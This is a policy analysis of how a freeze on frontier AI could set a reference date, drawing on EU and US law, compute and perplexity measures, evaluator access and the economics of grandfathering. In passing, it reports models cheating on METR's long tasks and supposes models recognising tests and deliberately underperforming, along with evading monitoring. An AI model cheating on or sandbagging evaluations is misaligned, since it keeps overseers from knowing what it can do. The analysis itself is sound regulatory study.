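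Whether a change ends the exemption depends on whether it affects something the Act regulates, not on how much compute it uses. The test is awkward to apply to an exempt system, because somebody has to decide whether a change affects compliance with requirements that the system has never had to meet. According to CERRE, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, so companies did not yet have its official view of which changes qualify.

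### When a general-purpose model becomes a new one

Whether a modified general-purpose model counts as new depends on who modifies it. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and that anything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers continually merge, compress and retrain their models, which makes it hard to tell one model from the next. It applies the 2027 deadline to an older model's whole lifecycle, so the provider's later versions of that model have the same deadline.

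A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and the new provider's duties cover only its modification.

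Suppose Lab A's model, released in Europe on 1 June 2025, took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Lab A retrains it in February 2026, October 2026 and June 2027, each time using 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the original compute. The table also shows how the test applies to another company that retrains Lab A's model in the same three rounds.

| Retraining | Total added | By Lab A | By a company that knows the original compute | By a company that can't find it out |
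|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | Same model | Below the threshold of 2.7 × 10^25 | Above the threshold of 3.3 × 10^24, so it becomes a provider |
| Second | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Same model | Below the threshold | Already a provider |
| Third | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Same model | Above the threshold, but only if the additions count together | Already a provider |

All of Lab A's versions count as the same model and must comply by 2 August 2027. Only another large pretraining run would produce a new model, which would get no extra time to comply. The guidelines describe such a run as foundational training on a large amount of data to build general capabilities. They set no limit on how much training a lab can add to existing weights before that training amounts to a new run.

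The other company's position after the third retraining is unclear, because the guidelines apply the threshold to "the modification" and do not specify whether several modifications are added together. If each one counts separately, a company could stay below the threshold indefinitely by retraining in small steps. If they are added together, the other company would become a provider at the third retraining. It presumably could not use the later deadline, because its modified model would not have been on the market in August 2025.

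Three small additions of compute can still change the duties on a model without making it a new one. If Lab A's model had started at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and each addition had been 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the third would have taken the total past 10^25, and the model would have been presumed to pose systemic risk. This is why the Commission expects providers to track total compute throughout a model's life.

The outcome is different under the high-risk rules. If Lab A also sells a system for ranking job applicants, none of the three retrainings can end that system's exemption, because they all happen before December 2027. A fourth retraining in 2028, however small, could end the exemption if it might affect the system's compliance with the Act.

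A freeze could not safely use the Commission's definition of a model. In the EU, treating a heavily retrained model as an old one gives Lab A extra time to comply, until August 2027 at most. Under a freeze with the same definition, Lab A could keep training its protected model without limit and end up with a model far beyond the frontier of the reference date.

Drafters could apply the one-third limit to the original developer and count all additions together. Lab A would then have to stop at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of extra training, about 270 times the 10^23 FLOP that the draft treaty on superintelligence would allow. This limit is probably too generous, because post-training has brought large gains while typically taking a fifth or less of a model's training compute. A lab might therefore get most of the benefit of a new model without reaching a third. The Commission regards compute as an imperfect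 proxy for capabilities.

The test for high-risk systems has the opposite weakness. It would stop Lab A from turning an old model into a much stronger one, but it would also discourage repairs, just as restarting a nine-month clock after every change would. The deterrent would be stronger than in the EU because Lab A might have to withdraw its model under a freeze, whereas a company that loses its exemption under EU law can keep selling the product once it complies.

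### Size thresholds in the United States

The three main state laws on frontier AI apply to developers above certain levels of compute and revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on the same day at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

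California's law does not exempt older models. A large developer's safety framework covers all its frontier models regardless of age, but the developer has to publish a separate report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Lab A would not have to publish a report on a model it released in 2025, but it would have to manage the model's risks under its framework. Published accounts of the New York and Illinois laws mention no such exemption either, though the statutes themselves would be stronger evidence.

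A federal proposal follows the same pattern. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million counts as large and would have a year from enactment to publish a framework covering all its frontier models, old and new.

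In this draft, a "material modification" is a significant change to the developer's safety framework, such as a new way of assessing risks, not a change to a model. The developer would have to publish the changed framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The draft defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, one that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the model's weights, adding a feature, and letting customers fine-tune the model. The developer would have to publish a new report before or when it deployed the modified model.

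That list does not include more training. Lab A could argue that a retrained model offered to the same customers in the same way has not been substantially modified, even if it is much more capable. The draft is not quite consistent, because its definition of a frontier model refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that retraining is a substantial modification. Lab A would also make the first judgment, since its own framework would describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

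The compute threshold partly closes this gap because it counts later training by the same developer. Lab A's model from the EU example begins at 8 × 10^25 operations and reaches exactly 10^26 after the second retraining. The third takes it to 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. This cumulative count suits a freeze better than the EU's one-third test, because a lab gains nothing by dividing its training into small steps.

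The revenue thresholds suit a freeze less well. Suppose Lab C, founded in August 2027, has plenty of investors and no parent company. It starts a run above 10^26 operations that December, and earns $20 million in 2028, $200 million in 2029 and $700 million in 2030. Under the federal draft, it would have no duties as a frontier developer until January 2030 and would not need a framework until 2031. This gap is tolerable in a transparency law, which is meant to spare small companies paperwork, but in a freeze it would let Lab C train beyond the frontier for two years while larger companies could not. If Lab C belonged to a large company, the parent's revenue would count and the gap would disappear. The trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, based on spending on research or compute, would cover an independent Lab C much earlier.

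For three years after enactment, the federal draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, at least some of the state rules could lapse and later return.

### Bans and older systems

None of these laws required Lab B to stop its training run because of a date. They add duties to models that companies may keep developing, or delay those duties, so they offer little evidence about how labs would respond to an order to halt. A company that gains two years to write documentation has much less at stake than one that would otherwise have to abandon a billion-dollar run. Regulators have also had little chance to test the laws' boundaries. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models, or require them to change a model or recall it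 from the market, until August 2026.

The list of banned practices in Article 5 is the closest thing to a freeze in the AI Act, and the exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't extend to it. The original bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council added bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Someone who uses a system for either purpose breaks the law, even if the system has been on sale for years. It is less clear whether the system's provider does too, because the new ban covers placing a system on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it for the first time. A provider could argue that it had already done so before the ban began.

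So EU lawmakers exempted older systems from new paperwork but not from bans on uses they considered unacceptable. If legislators came to consider frontier models unacceptable too, Lab A could not count on an exemption. But the new bans apply to sale and use, and the Omnibus expressly allows developers to build the underlying technical capabilities. A freeze on training would have to go further than any of these laws and specify what happens to unfinished training runs.

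## Establishing what the frontier was on a given day

Suppose a freeze has a reference date of 1 July 2027 and forbids anything more capable than the best model of that day. In 2029, Lab A wants to release a model that the regulator thinks exceeds this limit. To settle the dispute, they need a measurement from July 2027 that both accept and can repeat on the new model. A freeze that protects particular models and training runs needs less measurement but more evidence that each one existed on the reference date.

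A regulator could rely on the compute behind each model, its test scores, its perplexity, or a dated inventory of models and runs.

### Training compute and its decay

Training compute is the easiest of these measures to prove afterwards. A run's total doesn't change once the run ends, and scheduling logs and electricity bills provide evidence of how much the chips were used.

However, the same amount of compute yields more capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a run of C operations t years after the reference date is equivalent to a run of C × 6^t operations on that date. A cap of 10^26 operations would therefore allow, after one year, a capability that would have required 6 × 10^26 operations on the reference date.

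The sixfold figure is uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. The table shows the effective compute of a 10^26-operation cap at three possible rates of decline, in multiples of 10^26 operations on the reference date.

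| Efficiency gain per year | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

A regulator could try to hold capability constant by lowering the cap. At the sixfold rate, a cap of 10^26 would fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. But if the true rate were threefold, the cap after two years would be four times too low, and if it were tenfold, nearly three times too high. One rate also may not fit every size of model. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports experiments in which new algorithms saved proportionally more compute at larger scales, so a high cap may need to fall faster than a low one.

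Anthropic's recent models suggest that a cap of 10^26 training operations, the figure California uses to define a frontier model, might stop little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A freeze at 10^26 on 1 January 2026 would therefore have let Anthropic train most of the models it released that year.

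Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so a regulator would need the company's own records. It would also need a rule about which compute to count, because a lab spends compute on failed runs, small experiments and generating training data as well as on the run that produces the model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address the related problem of how to limit the compute that companies use to improve AI. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they ignore activities that use very little compute.

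The same bias could backfire in a baseline, because a broad count on the reference date gives each lab a higher starting figure, and therefore more room later if new runs are measured more narrowly. The same counting rule has to apply to both the baseline and later runs.

### Scores on tests and tasks

Test scores come closer to measuring what a freeze is meant to limit, but a single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) becomes less able to distinguish between models as their scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a broad exam published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored 90.2, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so it is nearly impossible to score much above 93 without cheating. If a law had used MMLU as its baseline in 2025, regulators could have detected almost no further improvement.

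The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers from the pattern of results. Two models can therefore be placed on one scale even if they took different tests, and harder tests can replace those that no longer distinguish between models.

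Epoch AI publishes dated scores with error ranges, which can be used to test a reference date such as 1 November 2024. The leading model without built-in reasoning on that date was an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released ten days earlier, with a score of 134.29 and a range of 129.85 to 138.73. Google's best model from that September scored 132.69 and its December model scored 135.16, both within Claude's range. A court could not tell from these scores whether the December model had gone beyond the November frontier. This comparison also leaves out reasoning models such as o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September.

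METR, the nonprofit evaluator, instead measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Its report on the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026 comes close to a dated statement of the frontier. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result for public models as about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and about an hour and a half at an 80 percent success rate.

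That range is too wide for a legal ceiling, and the figures can later change. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then corrected it to about 12. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes, because the model had cheated. A statute that copied the first figure would have had the wrong baseline. A preserved reference model would avoid this problem.

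Better tests may not arrive in time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks favor neat tasks with clear answers and greatly overstate what models do in messy real work. If he is right, a freeze based on benchmarks might block a model that is no more useful or dangerous in practice than the one it replaces. A comparison of two models could still hold if both scores are inflated equally, but nobody has established that they are.

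### Perplexity

OpenAI wants labs to use a measure that doesn't depend on any particular task. One such measure is perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that the developer kept out of the training data.

Suppose the test text has four tokens, and one model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/64, and its fourth root is about 0.35. Perplexity is the inverse of that root, about 2.83. A better model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

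OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the log-perplexities of its models on a sample of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to show transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of a correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent. Small differences in loss have accompanied very large differences in what models can do.

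Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. His main argument for the measure is that evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of, whereas a fall in loss may indicate abilities nobody has looked for.

He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for evolving limits on how far AI surpasses people. They also said a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. The condition for passing the first threshold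 would concern how well people can monitor the models.

Pachocki's proposal would create a series of conditional stops rather than a freeze at a date. His post did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times noted in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. But a regulator could use the same measure for a reference date, by recording each lab's lowest loss on that day and forbidding models with a lower one.

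Establishing what the frontier was requires scores that are comparable across labs. Microsoft has shown that this is possible in a favorable case. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and got 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The case was favorable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A model whose tokenizer makes longer tokens has fewer but harder predictions to make, so its score per token would look worse. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring per byte of text instead, which would remove this difference.

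The test text is also a problem. OpenAI acknowledges, according to Mowshowitz, that it held out only a small amount of data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of the measurement. A law would need a larger text, which would have to stay secret for as long as the freeze lasted, because any model trained on it would get an excellent score by remembering it.

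### Kaplan's reply

In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. IT之家 reproduced his comparison of four OpenAI models, with capability scores from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
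|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If a freeze in May 2024 had used GPT-4o's loss as its limit, OpenAI could still have released o1 and, with a margin of 0.002, o3. It could not have released GPT-4.5, which was weaker than either. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

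Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game the measure. A lab could adjust its training to worsen the reported loss without making the model worse, and so avoid the limit with almost no drawback, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A reference date would make this more tempting, since a lab would want to score as well as possible on that date and poorly afterwards. Test scores have a similar weakness if a model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

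His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Labs could also use the time to find better ways to train models, as Lorica pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and exploit them when the limit rose.

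The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that progress on loss will look slower as it approaches an unknown floor. Kaplan would still track loss, along with a model's capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Their main disagreement is over where dangerous new abilities are likely to come from. Regulators need not settle that question if the freeze sets ceilings on both loss and tested capability and stops any model that exceeds either, but it would then stop GPT-4.5 as well as o3.

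### How far the frontier moves in six months

The three possible reference dates in the example with Labs A, B and C were six months apart. How much that matters depends on the rate of progress, and METR published two measurements of that rate in November 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Schlangen cited this estimate against the Sanders-Casar bill. The acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. For the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI.

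The estimate rests largely on AECI scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR warned that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. It also saw reasons the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

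In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads METR's chart as showing a current trend of 29 points a year. If so, moving the reference date by six months would move the frontier by 14.5 points, nearly the distance between GPT-4o and o1 in Kaplan's comparison. At the older rate, the same change in date would move it by about 8 points.

Measurements of loss support the same conclusion. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures OpenAI had published for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.078 in six months, which is almost exactly the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

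That second line covers less than a year of models from one company, tested on one set of code. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. OpenAI gave a partly similar explanation, attributing the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. If so, projecting the line into 2027 would be a mistake. But the jump would still matter to anyone choosing a date, because a ceiling taken from OpenAI's best model in January 2026 would have been much lower than one from July, even if progress slowed again afterwards.

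At 29 points a year, the frontier moves about half a point a week, while the error range on a single model's score in the Epoch index can extend more than four points in each direction. If Anthropic's index is about as precise, drafters can use test scores to tell a January frontier from a July one, but not to settle whether a model belongs to the last week of June or the first week of July. To date a model that precisely, they have to rely on records of when it existed.

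### Models that outsiders have not seen

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Customers could not use the model, and outsiders knew it mainly through its results. Pachocki wrote in November that the breakthroughs had begun once OpenAI upgraded to a model, which he didn't name, with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

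Suppose the reference date had been 6 October. If "the frontier" meant the best released model, OpenAI already had a better one, and the law would have to specify whether OpenAI could keep it, continue using it internally or release it later. If it meant the best model in existence, every rival could train up to the level of the mathematics model, which only OpenAI had reached. OpenAI would also be the only company able to prove what that level was. If each company had its own baseline, OpenAI would keep its lead and Lab C would have no baseline.

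Anthropic also has unreleased models. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR's report refers to three recent ones as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Another, called Unreleased 2022, dates from four years earlier. Mowshowitz observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

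The gap between companies' internal and public models varies. In its report on early 2026, METR thought the internal models could probably manage tasks of 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for public ones. dprkay found that two of the models in METR's Anthropic chart differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress, from public models of the same date, and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained model. Sometimes a company holds a model back for much longer. Amodei has said Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026.

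### A dated inventory

An inventory would list every model a lab possessed on the reference date and every training run in progress, public or not. For a finished model, the lab could file a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights that changes if the file changes. Years later, Lab A could show that a model was the one it had registered in July 2027, without having handed over the weights in the meantime.

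A hash proves that a file existed by the day the lab registered it, but not that the lab's list of runs is complete. Labs have a reason to add half-serious runs if the law protects everything listed, and to leave runs out if it orders them to delete whatever exceeds the frontier. Compute records would help with both problems, because inspectors could compare the chip-hours a lab had available with the chip-hours its listed runs used, and ask about the rest.

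Runs in progress are harder to document than finished models. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work. An inventory dated during that pause would need to record whether a paused run was still under way. It should probably also record each run's latest checkpoint and planned compute, because otherwise a lab could turn a modest run into a huge one after the reference date and claim that this was the run it had registered.

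At present, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for such dates. When Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, Tech Trenches objected in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original date and nobody would see the run begin. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches was willing to believe that something had moved. Drafters could make the inventory similarly credible by requiring executives to sign it and penalising false entries.

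### Evaluators as witnesses

Someone independent would still have to check the inventory, and a few people may already be in a position to do it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

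Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered what METR calls the "July 15th models". METR assessed those models from non-public data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from them had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside body can therefore examine a company's position on a past date, and may disagree with the company about it.

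Confirming that a model existed is easier than judging how dangerous it was, so certifying an inventory would in one way be a narrower job. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the METR team that assessed the company's acceleration saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing. Evaluators with that kind of access could probably confirm the models they were shown and rerun the tests. To certify that there were no others, they would need to search storage systems and compute logs themselves, and the announcements give them no legal right to do so.

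Secrecy is a smaller obstacle here than in METR's published work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publication would have given other labs a roadmap for going faster. An inventory, by contrast, could stay sealed with a regulator or a court until a dispute arose, though the ceiling would have to be disclosed because Lab C has to know what it may train.

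Timing is a harder problem. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and on dprkay's reading of the trend, the frontier moves about six points in that time. If evaluators started work on the reference date, the company's AI development would have advanced before they finished. They would need the labs to preserve logs and checkpoints on the day itself, and ideally to have practised doing so beforehand.

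The two announcements also cover only Anthropic and OpenAI, which invited their evaluators and chose the terms. Microsoft, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would need outside evaluators too, or the reference date would depend on trusting those developers' own accounts.

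## How firms behave before a cut-off date

If labs know the reference date in advance, they have a reason to act before it. For example, if a freeze will protect models finished by 1 January 2028, a lab may speed up its training run, cut its testing short, or start a run earlier than it otherwise would have. This rush could result in more frontier models than if nobody had proposed a freeze.

Economists have mostly studied how firms behave before a cut-off date as part of the broader question of whether people who invested under an old rule should be exempt from a new one. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School gave different answers to that question. Other researchers have measured what landowners and gun makers did when they expected a new rule.

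### Why exemptions encourage risky investment

Kaplow (1986) argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that uncertainty about what the government will do is much like any other business risk. Markets normally determine how much of a risk people insure and how much they bear, and he thought markets would usually handle changes in the law more efficiently than government relief would.

*Transition Policy* (2003) compares legal change to flooding. If the government compensates flood victims, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits while taxpayers cover the flood losses. An exemption from a new law has the same effect. A company deciding whether to make a product that may prove dangerous should allow for the chance of a ban, but it won't if it expects the ban to exempt whatever it has already built.

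Suppose Lab B can spend $1 billion on a training run that will bring in $1.5 billion if it can sell the model, and it sees a 40 percent chance of a freeze that would make the model worthless. Its expected income is $0.9 billion, so it doesn't start. If it is sure the freeze will exempt its model, it expects the full $1.5 billion and goes ahead. The exemption then leads to one more of the models the freeze was meant to prevent.

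Kaplow would sometimes apply a new rule retroactively. If a product was dangerous all along and the regulator only found out later, firms should have made less of it from the start, and the prospect of paying for past harm encourages them to do so. But if the danger arose from a later change in circumstances, the earlier production did no harm, and a retroactive penalty would deter too much of it. Either case could arise with frontier AI. A model that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous from the day the lab finishes it, whereas another may become dangerous only when somebody builds better tools around it.

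The argument depends on the new law being a good one. If the freeze were a mistake, discouraging runs beforehand would add to the damage, as Kaplow accepts. The argument also depends on firms being able to cope with the risk by buying insurance or spreading losses among many shareholders. Shavell (2024), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, finds that insurance against changes in the law is largely unavailable, because one change causes losses to many policyholders at once. He concludes that new standards should generally be somewhat milder than they would be if firms could insure. A freeze would be an extreme case, since labs, chip makers and data center owners could all lose money on the same day. But a milder freeze would leave some of the danger that justified it.

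### When an exemption is worth having

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, considers firms that have already spent money on safety. In his example, a firm owns a device that reduces the chance of an accident to 7 percent. The regulator then learns that an accident would do $700,000 of harm. A new device costing $20,000 would reduce the chance to 5 percent, preventing $14,000 of expected harm (2 percent of $700,000). That is less than the device costs, so the firm should keep the old one. A firm just entering the business has no device, so the new one would reduce its accident risk by far more, and the firm should have to install it.

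Small changes in the figures can reverse the answer. In the second pair of cases below, the new device costs $22,000 and reduces the chance of an accident to 4 percent.

| Situation | Net cost of switching | Expected harm prevented | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident would do $700,000 of harm | $20,000 | $14,000 | Exempt the firm |
| The same, but the old device needs $9,000 of maintenance | $11,000 | $14,000 | Make it switch |
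| An accident would do $900,000 of harm | $22,000 | $27,000 | Make it switch |
| The same, but replacing the old device costs another $8,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | Exempt the firm |

Lab A should keep its finished model if the total loss from withdrawing it would exceed the harm prevented. The cost of training doesn't count, because Lab A has spent that money either way. If withdrawal would cost Lab A and its customers $3 billion and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, Lab A should keep the model. Lab B's half-finished run is harder to defend on these grounds, because nobody uses the model yet and Lab B must spend more to finish it.

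Shavell's case for an exemption is weaker for firms that took no earlier precautions. They deserve one only if adding a safeguard to something old costs much more than building it into something new, as when a factory must be renovated before a smoke scrubber can be installed. This weaker case applies to frontier labs, which have developed most of their models without binding safety standards. A filter on a model's answers probably costs about the same for an old model as for a new one, and a regulator could require it for both. The case for an exemption is stronger when a safeguard requires retraining the model from scratch.

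He would also limit how long some exemptions last. A house 30 feet from the road when a new rule requires 50 will always be expensive to move, and the benefit of moving it is mostly aesthetic, so a permanent exemption makes sense. An old power plant needs more repairs every year while pollution controls keep improving, so its exemption should end at some point unless the owner can justify keeping it. AI safeguards also improve, which is a reason to review Lab A's protected position periodically, even though a model's weights don't wear out.

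### Where the economists disagree

Shavell thinks the criticism of exemptions applies mainly to taxes and strict liability, under which a firm pays for whatever harm it causes. Such a firm already takes its past spending into account when it decides whether to buy a new device, so it needs no exemption. He argues that when the government instead sets a standard, the prospect of an exemption can't distort the firm's earlier choice of equipment, because the regulator made that choice.

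That answer doesn't fit the period before a freeze, when no regulator decides which runs Lab B may start. Shavell also concedes that a firm might enter a harmful business early to gain exempt status, and that this makes exemptions desirable less often than his basic model implies. His reasoning and Kaplow's therefore support the same conclusion about starting a run, but they differ over Lab A's finished model. Shavell would exempt it if withdrawing it would be wasteful. Kaplow would reply that Lab A trained it partly because it expected finished models to be exempt.

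Nash and Revesz (2007) argue in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them. They criticise the Bush administration's policy on modernising old plants, which they say encouraged some worthwhile work but discouraged other work that owners would otherwise have done.

Defenders of exemptions usually argue that they are fair because firms relied on the old law. Kaplow considers this circular. A firm can reasonably expect an exemption only where governments normally grant them, so its expectation can't show that governments should grant them. A lab that began a billion-dollar training run in 2026, after three years of public calls for a pause, would find it especially hard to claim that a freeze surprised it.

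### When it pays to hurry

Lab B's decision comes down to four quantities. Let V be the value of protected status, p0 the chance that Lab B finishes in time at its normal pace, p1 the chance if it hurries, and c the cost of hurrying. Lab B hurries if

(p1 − p0) × V > c.

Suppose protection is worth $4 billion to Lab B, and hurrying costs $1 billion but raises its chance of finishing in time from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected gain from hurrying is 0.4 × $4 billion, or $1.6 billion, which is more than the cost, so Lab B hurries.

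V can exceed the loss that protection prevents. Kaplow notes that a ban on new manufacturers may leave existing ones better off because it shields them from competition. Under a freeze, a protected lab could charge more for a model that nobody else is allowed to match. This advantage shrinks as more labs qualify, so a rush to qualify removes part of the gain that motivates it.

The table applies the formula to labs in other positions, with amounts in billions of dollars.

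| Lab's position | p0 | p1 | V | Gain from haste | c | Hurries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through its run | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4 | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
| Nearly finished | 0.9 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| Only just started | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| Halfway, but several rivals will also qualify | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 1 | No |
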